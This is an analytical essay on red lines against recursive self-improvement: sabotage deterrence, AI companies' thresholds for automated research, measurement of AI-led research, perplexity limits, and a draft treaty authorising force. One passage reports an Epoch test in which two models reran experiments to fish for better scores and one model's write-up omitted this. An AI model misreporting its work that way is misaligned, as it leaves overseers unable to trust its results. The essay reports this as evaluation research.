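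Moving the line back to the ability to automate research would give rivals more warning, but it would also forbid much of the work that a narrow line was meant to allow. Abecassis points out that a developer can acquire this ability without aiming at automated research. A model that is better at programming in general will probably be better at programming AI, so a ban on the ability could cover almost any leading model.

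### Whether any moment stands out

Wildeford and Delaney see nothing in AI development as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. If the United States advances gradually towards superintelligence, they ask, what level of progress should China treat as too much? They consider even the building of a bomb by a new nuclear power to be a clear and visible line. (Iran's programme suggests that they are too optimistic about that one.)

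Rehman and colleagues worry that uncertainty would make governments more dangerous. With no obvious threshold to look for, each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and a misreading could start a war. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr predicts that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. He thinks this gradual path would reduce the temptation to attack, but concedes that this could change if a single, profound threshold appeared. Fully automated AI research is the most plausible candidate.

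Whether it qualifies depends on how companies automate their research. If a company handed its laboratories over to AI on a particular day, spies would have an event to detect. Abecassis instead expects AI's contribution to rise smoothly, with no such event. The industry's progress since he wrote looks more like what he described. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who said the company had largely automated the training of experimental models, with AI systems running experiments under human direction. This is still AI-assisted research by the definition in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but it is hard to say which further step would make it a recursion.

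Specialists have not settled what counts as recursive self-improvement either. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an Institute for Security and Technology article, Jackson asks how to distinguish it from routine AI development. One difficulty raised in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* is that "self-improvement" might cover something as mundane as optimising a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions.

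A state could respond to small steps with small attacks. Delaney calls recursive self-improvement "quite fuzzy and continuous" as a red line, but notes that China would probably start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show Washington where China's limits lay before either side had to consider war. Hendrycks and Khoja also see early escalation as a way to send a message. Small attacks would make salami tactics less attractive, because even a small step could meet a response.

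But sabotage can communicate a red line only if the other side recognises it as sabotage. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends covert attacks partly because training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage hard to distinguish from bad luck. A developer that blames a failed run on faulty equipment will not learn that it has come too close to a rival's red line. Recognisable sabotage also carries more risk of retaliation.

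### What Delaney's probabilities measure

Delaney reduces the case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction to three claims, assuming for simplicity that the United States is ahead and China is the one threatening sabotage. He gives each a probability:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If China expects this, it will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
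3. If China takes such action, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or roughly 25%. Delaney describes the claims as largely independent, but the multiplication doesn't require this, because each later probability already assumes the earlier claims are true. The result is sensitive to small changes. Raising all three figures by ten percentage points gives about 39%, and lowering them by ten gives 15%.

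Delaney is 25% confident that threats or attacks will slow American AI development by at least six months. This is one analyst's estimate, and it is not the probability that a red line at fully automated AI research would work. The lack of a clear line is only one of several reasons Delaney gives for doubting that China would act, and China might act over something else, such as an enormous new data centre. The estimate also doesn't cover whether the restraint would last for years or make the world safer, which Delaney treats as separate questions.

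How likely rivals are to act also depends on what counts as action. In a comment on Delaney's review, one reader put the chance of low-level Chinese sabotage at about 95% and of the most extreme attacks at about 20%. Low-level sabotage might not achieve much. Abecassis reports that in war games the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both continued at a slower pace. He had not yet seen a game in which attacks halted development, even when they were unrestricted.

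### Testing the line against the three conditions

The line does worst on the condition that a rival must be unable to reach the unwanted result without crossing it. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence would probably come from a recursion, but a rival might get most of the benefit without starting one. Suppose AI does 90% of the research work at 100 times human speed, while people do the other 10% at the usual speed. If the tasks follow one another,

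speedup = 1 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90/100) ≈ 9.

That is close to the tenfold speedup in the paper's illustration, even though the laboratory has not fully automated its research. If AI did 99% of the work, the speedup would be about 50. The calculation ignores chip shortages and other factors, but it suggests that a developer could get a large speedup without technically crossing the line by keeping a few people at work.

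A broader prohibition would close some of this gap. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), an international group of scientists proposed in 2024 that AI should work on improving itself or other AI only where people have expressly approved the work and take part in it. The criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear, since a manager who just clicks a button before each new generation has technically approved it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect meaningful human inspection to slow a recursion greatly, so as a rough test, supervision that does not slow the work is probably not meaningful.

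Monitoring is possible but difficult. Satellites can find the large data centre that thousands of automated AI researchers would need, but they can't show whether its chips are doing research or answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues think a foreign intelligence service could easily find out at most companies if it knew of a single undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging service. Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that reliable observation is harder than they acknowledge.

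It could also become harder as automation advanced. Spies can intercept messages in which employees discuss their experiments, and some employees might be willing to talk. According to the comments on Delaney's review, a developer may be able to dispense with those employees once AI agents do all the work, which would deprive foreign spies of their best human sources. Spies could still target the agents' records, but they would have to find and interpret them quickly.

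The strongest argument for this line is its clarity. "No fully autonomous AI research" is short and refers to something engineers can discuss, unlike AGI, whose meaning varies between companies. A former researcher at a leading laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy" in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. A rule that leaves little to judgement has some merit, provided that everyone uses the same rule.

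*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the TIME article that launched the paper, describes more than one line. It imagines the United States threatening sabotage when China reaches the "cusp" of recursively improving superintelligence, but then urges Washington to warn that any destabilizing project will provoke retaliation, especially one that aims at superintelligence. A project could have that aim for years before it came close to recursive self-improvement. An official in Beijing would want to know whether the danger began with the aim, the approach to recursive self-improvement, or the recursive self-improvement itself.

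In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues look forward to a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. The trigger therefore depends on who is supervising the research and on whose behalf, as well as on whether AI is doing it, so one data centre could be a target while another running the same software at the same speed is not.

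In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research through international cooperation. In response, IFP proposed specifying which activities posed severe risks and shifting resources away from them once they passed a threshold, but it left the thresholds for later analysis. By then, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic were predicting that AI research would be fully automated by 2028.

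## How AI companies define and measure automated AI research

The companies closest to automating AI research have already set thresholds for when they would consider it dangerous. These thresholds are part of their safety policies and are meant to help them decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, not to help a foreign government decide when to attack. But the companies can see everything that happens in their own laboratories, so if they struggle to define full automation, a rival state will find it even harder.

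### What the thresholds cover

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most detailed definition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, covers AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. It applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Hendrycks and colleagues give much the same reason for rival states to fear an intelligence recursion. The policy's fields include energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research.

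The company will count the threshold as met in either of two cases. In one, its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. In the other, AI progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and progress looks likely to accelerate further.

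Doubling the rate of progress is a more demanding test than it sounds. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples its computing power and also makes its algorithms three times as efficient, a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate it would fit two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81.

Researchers who get twice as much done in a day will not necessarily produce anything like this, because progress doesn't rise in proportion to effort.

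OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection.

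The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework distinguish AI that substantially accelerates AI progress from AI that could do all the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at a similar cost. OpenAI and Google judged their leading models of mid-2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to be below these levels.

All three companies consider whether AI could replace their researchers and whether it has sped up progress, but their thresholds differ. A twofold speedup could cross Anthropic's threshold but would fall far short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which requires a fivefold speedup. American companies therefore already have several definitions of the "fully automated AI research" that a foreign government might threaten to act against.

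### How Anthropic's line moved

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split that threshold into a lower level, at which a model could fully automate entry-level research work, and a higher one, at which a model would dramatically accelerate progress.

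By early 2026 Anthropic was having trouble showing that its models were still below the lower threshold. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later it replaced the entire policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The policy now has no threshold for entry-level research work, though Anthropic concedes that adding earlier thresholds might be sensible. A separate category covers models that could sabotage the company's work from within.

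Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow if other companies don't.

The company would still delay in some circumstances. If it had a model above the AI research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. If all competitors with such models had strong safety measures, it would delay as needed to match those measures. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

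The red line for companies was absolute but now depends partly on rivals' progress. A Chinese advance could end an American company's pause, because the promise to pause lapses once the lead is gone. That reasoning is defensible for a single firm, but any government could use it to excuse ignoring a red line.

Anthropic has also had to clarify its wording. In February it described the speedup as compressing two years of past progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, a reading Anthropic ruled out in April. In July it addressed a harder case, in which AI does much of the research but the overall pace of progress stays the same because other sources of improvement are declining. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since there would be less reason to expect a runaway trend. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult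 to operationalize".

One part of the policy looks more promising as a trigger. Anthropic's published risk reports must cover any internal model that it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This is an activity, and nearly the same one as running Hendrycks's fleet of thousands of AIs. The reports appear every three to six months, and Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis once it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed. That is quick for a company, but research at ten times the normal speed would make ten months of progress in that time. The commitment is voluntary, and Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July.

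### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimated how much of its own research had been handed over to AI. Anthropic presented the figures as a way for the public and governments to see what was happening inside the labs. It estimated that the share of its AI R&D work that Claude "leads" was 26% in August (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget, 2026), up from under 1% in February.

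IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its research. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then graded the tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

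AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. There was therefore no recursion at Anthropic in August by the strict definition in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Claude could lead 100% of the work without meeting that definition, as long as people continued to supervise.

Anthropic also reports that one monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week for further checks, and that only around 50 of them reach a person. These are checks for dangerous behaviour, so the figures don't measure how closely scientists follow the research itself. A foreign government that had agreed to tolerate "supervised" research would want to know whether that meant checks for dangerous behaviour or scientists following the research.

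An obvious weakness of the 26% figure is that a Claude model graded Claude's work. The figure is also a share of tasks, not of progress, and the remaining 74% might include the few decisions that matter most. Anthropic has tested Claude on one such decision, choosing what to try next when a research session reaches a difficult point. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score against human researchers on these choices rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

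### Whether AI can do a whole project

In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI examined whether a model could take a research project from idea to result. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new technique for the later stages of training, and gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time. The benchmark was a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method or had internet access.

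Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. Sol would have scored 35% on a generous reading, but its technique slowed training, and Epoch compared results after equal running time. Even Sol's modest improvement seems to have come from methods it had already learned. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better but still fell short of the human method's gain, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

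The models' reports were misleading. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5's working notes described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns. Epoch's staff had to check everything, which cancels some of the benefit of automation. A spy who stole the write-ups would have overestimated what the models had achieved.

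In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had found something similar. They gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents completed all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the unpublished work rejected both results.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though this evidence concerns a handful of projects and they stress that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. Their conclusion is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work at Anthropic, because a company can hand over thousands of well-defined tasks long before it can hand over a whole project.

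### How much faster research has become

A third kind of measurement tracks the pace of progress, regardless of who does the work. A small team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying this pace. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team examined internal test results, training compute, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

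The doubling is uncertain. Different analyses of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling, so METR's range extends from far below that threshold to well above it.

There is also a question of what to compare with. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. This can be true even if METR is right. If progress has gone from a pace of 1 to a pace of 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would be 1.2:

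2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7.

Progress would be twice as fast as it used to be, and about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Anyone setting a red line at "twice as fast" would need to specify whether the baseline is the earlier pace or the pace without AI.

Counting output is easier but less informative. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled how much each researcher got done. Some of his colleagues disagree.

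Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Foreign governments would get the conclusions without most of that evidence, and a suspicious government might doubt the conclusions as well as the evidence it couldn't see.

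Tests of skill are also running into limits. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can reliably complete. The Next Web reports that this length had been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, close to the most METR could measure without new tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the skills relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A capability-based trigger is of little use if the only test for it cannot measure capabilities at the trigger level.

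### How much warning a rival would get

Anthropic's figures for February and August can show how much warning a rival might have. What follows is an illustration and not a forecast, since two points don't make a trend and the first is known only to be under 1%. Treat it as exactly 1%. If the share of research that Claude leads rises in a straight line, it gains 25 percentage points every six months, and the remaining 74 points take

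74 ÷ 25 × 6 ≈ 18 months.

If it instead grows by a constant percentage, multiplying by 26 every six months, it reaches 100% in

6 × ln(100 ÷ 26) ÷ ln(26) ≈ 2.5 months.

That would have been mid-November 2026, which looks far too early given what Epoch found in October. New technologies more often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A standard S-curve through the same two points reaches 90% after about five and a half months and 99% after nine and a half.

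If a rival government needs four and a half months to notice, decide and act, the table gives the latest point at which it could start.

| Path after August 2026 | Time left | Share led by AI when the response must start |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line to 100% | 18 months | about 81% |
| S-curve to 90% | 5.5 months | just under 40% |
| Constant percentage growth to 100% | 2.5 months | about 9%, reached in June |

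A trigger at 50% would leave more than enough time on the straight line but come too late on either of the other paths. The government could not tell which path it was on until much of the time had passed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from METR's report that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

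The salami objection to this red line is that automation increases gradually, and no single increase is worth a crisis. Assuming linear growth, Claude's share rises by about four percentage points a month. It's hard to imagine a government risking war because the share rose from 26% to 30%, and any threshold it chose in advance would be no easier to justify than a slightly higher or lower one.

But outsiders did not get monthly figures. They learned in September that the share had grown by 25 points since February. The objection is about a defender who sees each small increase and can't justify responding to it, whereas here the increases had already happened before anyone abroad could look up the figures. Publishing more often would fix that, but outsiders would then be back to seeing a series of small increases.

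Companies automate work because it is profitable, and they need not be trying to test a rival state's patience. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which gives the company a commercial reason to automate review next, regardless of what a foreign government has said.

The best candidate for a clear threshold in Anthropic's figures is the first fully autonomous (AL5) task, since they showed none in August 2026. Schelling thought a difference in kind, such as that between none and some, was easier to defend than a difference of degree. A ban on any AL5 work would therefore stand out in a way that a ban on 50% AL4 work does not. However, the first task to reach AL5 may well be trivial, such as tidying up data, and a state that responded to it would look absurd.

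### What AI researchers think of red lines

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. One of the 25 was the researcher who complained that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it matches the risk. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

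Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were split over red lines, but almost all favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reporting on how far companies had automated their research. The sample was not random, so the split is weak evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks. Field and colleagues also defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response by developers or governments, and someone who supports such a limit in regulation might strongly oppose airstrikes to enforce it.

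The complaint about concreteness concerned thresholds such as a particular benchmark score, and Anthropic's experience supports it. In 2024 the company stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because they might miss new risks or raise false alarms, and began asking for a reasoned case that a model was well below the threshold. It then had the opposite problem, because the reasoned case depended on subjective judgement.

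One participant warned that red lines set too early could hold back useful work, while those set too late would be "useless when you actually need them". Another, at a leading company, expected that AI might pass any threshold set for the near term and that this might turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Events since then fit this view so far. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it without the world obviously becoming more dangerous on any particular day.

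Participants disagreed about whether a natural threshold lies further ahead. One company researcher thought there was a "bootstrapping level", at which models could judge their own answers well enough that human time would stop limiting progress. If so, there is a step worth defending, but it would be a change in what models can do, and outsiders might not see it happen. A second company researcher saw no such moment and expected AI's role to keep growing gradually. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there generally considered an intelligence explosion impossible or years away.

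### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of line, based on how well a model predicts text. A language model learns in its first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, by guessing the next token in a vast amount of writing. For each token, it gives a probability to every possibility. Its loss is the average of

−ln(probability given to the token that actually came next),

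and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gave the right token a probability of one in eight, its loss would be ln 8, or about 2.1, and its perplexity would be 8. It would be as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower is better.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this process, and that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Under his proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

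OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Models would have taken more than two years at the old rate to reach a limit set 0.05 below the latest model's loss, but would take about four months at the new rate, which is less time than the slow-moving government described above needs to respond.

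Perplexity has a clear advantage over training compute because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to work on shared measures, and said companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

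DeepSeek built R1 by applying reinforcement learning to a base model it already had, and most of R1's reasoning skill came from that later training. A limit on pretraining loss would have treated R1 and the base model as the same. In Altman's terms, such a limit is incomplete, and companies could get around it just by looking for the next best way to improve their products.

The proposal could still help companies that want to limit themselves jointly, since each could publish results on the same text, though Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's figures give its competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Rival states would have more reason than companies to be secretive and to distrust each other. A foreign government could not work out a model's perplexity without running the base model on the test text, and a company that wanted to look less advanced could hand over results from an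 older model.

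## Draft treaties that limit computing power and threaten force

Several groups that want to prevent superintelligence have proposed limits on the computing power used in training, because a foreign government can see a building full of chips but not how well a model predicts text. The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It is unusually explicit about force. If a country breaks the limits, other signatories may sabotage or bomb its data centres, and the rest promise not to retaliate.

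### From an article in TIME to a draft treaty

The idea goes back to *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a March 2023 article in TIME by Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, cap the computing power used in any training run, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. Militaries would not be exempt. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he was prepared to accept airstrikes before anyone had trained anything on it.

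Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking readers to fear a hypothetical catastrophe more than the nuclear war his remedy might cause. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty partly answers this by arguing that states that come to see superintelligence as a threat may attack one another's projects even without a treaty, so an agreement with inspections and a procedure for disputes should make war less likely. That is plausible if governments do come to see superintelligence as a threat, but if they don't, a treaty that authorises attacks creates a new danger.

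Later in 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* put the cap into treaty language, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. The MIRI draft does the same in much more detail. It is milder than Yudkowsky's article in that it would let large clusters keep running under inspection, so people could keep using existing chatbots.

### What the draft limits

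The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for this ability, so the draft limits training. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The draft does not restrict runs below 10²² FLOP.

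A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the agreement. Governments could not recall the many models already released to the public, but they could stop companies from substantially improving them.

These limits are well below what leading AI models already use. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the maximum by mid-2025. They point out that earlier arms treaties also set limits below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

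The draft also limits chips, measuring computing capacity in Nvidia H100s. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s would have to declare the chips and keep them where inspectors could reach them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all clusters above the limit. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, and signatories would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

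A cap on computing power would gradually lose its effect if algorithms kept becoming more efficient. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training, into training across scattered sites, and into better AI chips. Applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would remain legal, and some could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP with special permission.

The treaty's technical body could change the thresholds, subject to a veto by the United States or China, and in an emergency its head could change them immediately for up to 30 days. Some power like this is necessary because a fixed number would soon be out of date. But it makes the red line less predictable, because the limit could drop while a developer was partway through a training run that was legal when it started.

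### When states may use force

Article XII of the draft authorises "Protective Actions", which include cyber operations against AI projects, the seizure of chip clusters, and military attacks on AI hardware. A signatory may take them if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is carrying out, or about to carry out, activities aimed at superintelligence that break the treaty's limits. It may act against members, countries that never joined and countries that have left.

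Proving that a project is aimed at superintelligence could be very hard, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build it. In practice, this makes the trigger depend on activity rather than intent. The presumption does not cover hidden chips, so a government that discovered an idle secret cluster would still have to show what it was for, even though that would be the best time to stop the project.

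Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", a state must first try other measures, such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Under the dispute procedure, a government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's Executive Council calls for an inspection, the government must admit inspectors within 24 hours.

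Any attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians as far as the mission allows. The attacker may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement explaining what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. The attack must end once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped, once the owner has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips, or once the attacker decides that the threat has passed.

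Most treaties leave this kind of enforcement unstated. Scher and colleagues wrote it down to make the threat clearer and to restrain the attacker. If the threat were only implied, governments would have no agreed rule about civilians or about when to stop using force.

They cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These cases show that states will use force to stop a weapons programme. They offer less assurance that states will follow rules when they do so, because the strikes on Iran matched the declared red lines only loosely.

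The procedure is weakest between the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. They would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. The council must approve every challenge inspection, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. (Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.) The council would also review attacks afterwards, but it could not condemn an American strike unless the United States agreed.

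A veto would at least be informative, because refusing to open a suspicious warehouse would make the other government more suspicious. Each country's intelligence services would also keep investigating, as the draft requires. The promise not to retaliate is harder to rely on. A government whose data centre has just been bombed may well change its mind, and a country outside the treaty never made that promise.

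### How quickly a cluster reaches the limit

The limits on chips and on training fit together through a simple calculation:

training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second).

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40% of an H100's peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A data centre with 100,000 chips then performs 4 × 10¹⁹ a second, and

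10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days,

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 25,000 seconds ≈ 7 hours.

The table repeats this for smaller clusters. Its last column shows how soon after the treaty takes effect Scher and colleagues want authorities to have found clusters of each size.

| Chips | Time to 10²² FLOP (permission needed) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (banned) | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Target for finding clusters |
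|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9.5 months | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 79 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years | Year 2 |

They estimate that chips would reach the banned amount of computing about two and a half times faster, because they assume less precise arithmetic and fuller use of each chip. By their estimates, 100,000 chips would take under three hours and 16 chips would take two years.

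No government could detect, discuss and stop a violation in seven hours. The treaty's own procedure allows five days for an explanation and one more for admitting inspectors. In those six days, the largest cluster in the table would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit. Almost any violation by a large data centre would therefore count as time-sensitive, and the emergency exception could easily become the usual route to an attack.

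The limit can still be useful if it is set well below the level of computing that is dangerous. For example, a country might secretly plan a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, break the limit on the first day, and need four more weeks to finish. A rival that responds within two weeks would be too late to enforce the limit but could stop the run about halfway through. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the country would finish the model before breaking it.

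A rival that needs four and a half months, like the slow-moving government imagined earlier, would miss the entire run. It would have to rely on signs that appear before training starts, such as chip deliveries, new power lines or the expulsion of inspectors. So the 16-chip rule probably matters more than the limit on training. If inspectors are already in every building where an illegal run could be completed in a few hours, nobody has to detect the run from abroad, and turning the inspectors away becomes the trigger for action.

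States would also have to find clusters that inspectors don't know about. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and satellite images can show the substations and transmission lines that supply them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of around 10,000 chips. They are unsure whether agencies could find clusters of 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

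The clusters that are easiest to hide are also the slowest. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would break the limit in a month but would need eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. But there could be many such clusters. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least 100 clusters of that size. Better algorithms would also let each cluster do more. If training kept becoming three times as efficient each year, as it has in the past, after three years 1,000 hidden chips could do training that would have taken 27,000 at the start.

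### Triggers in other plans

Other plans for restricting advanced AI set different limits. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives an example with a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's. It also limits the speed at which anyone may run an AI system to 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 250,000 chips on the assumption used above. A company could stay within any training limit and still run a huge number of AI researchers. The speed limit would restrict how many it could run in one system, a matter the MIRI draft leaves to inspectors.

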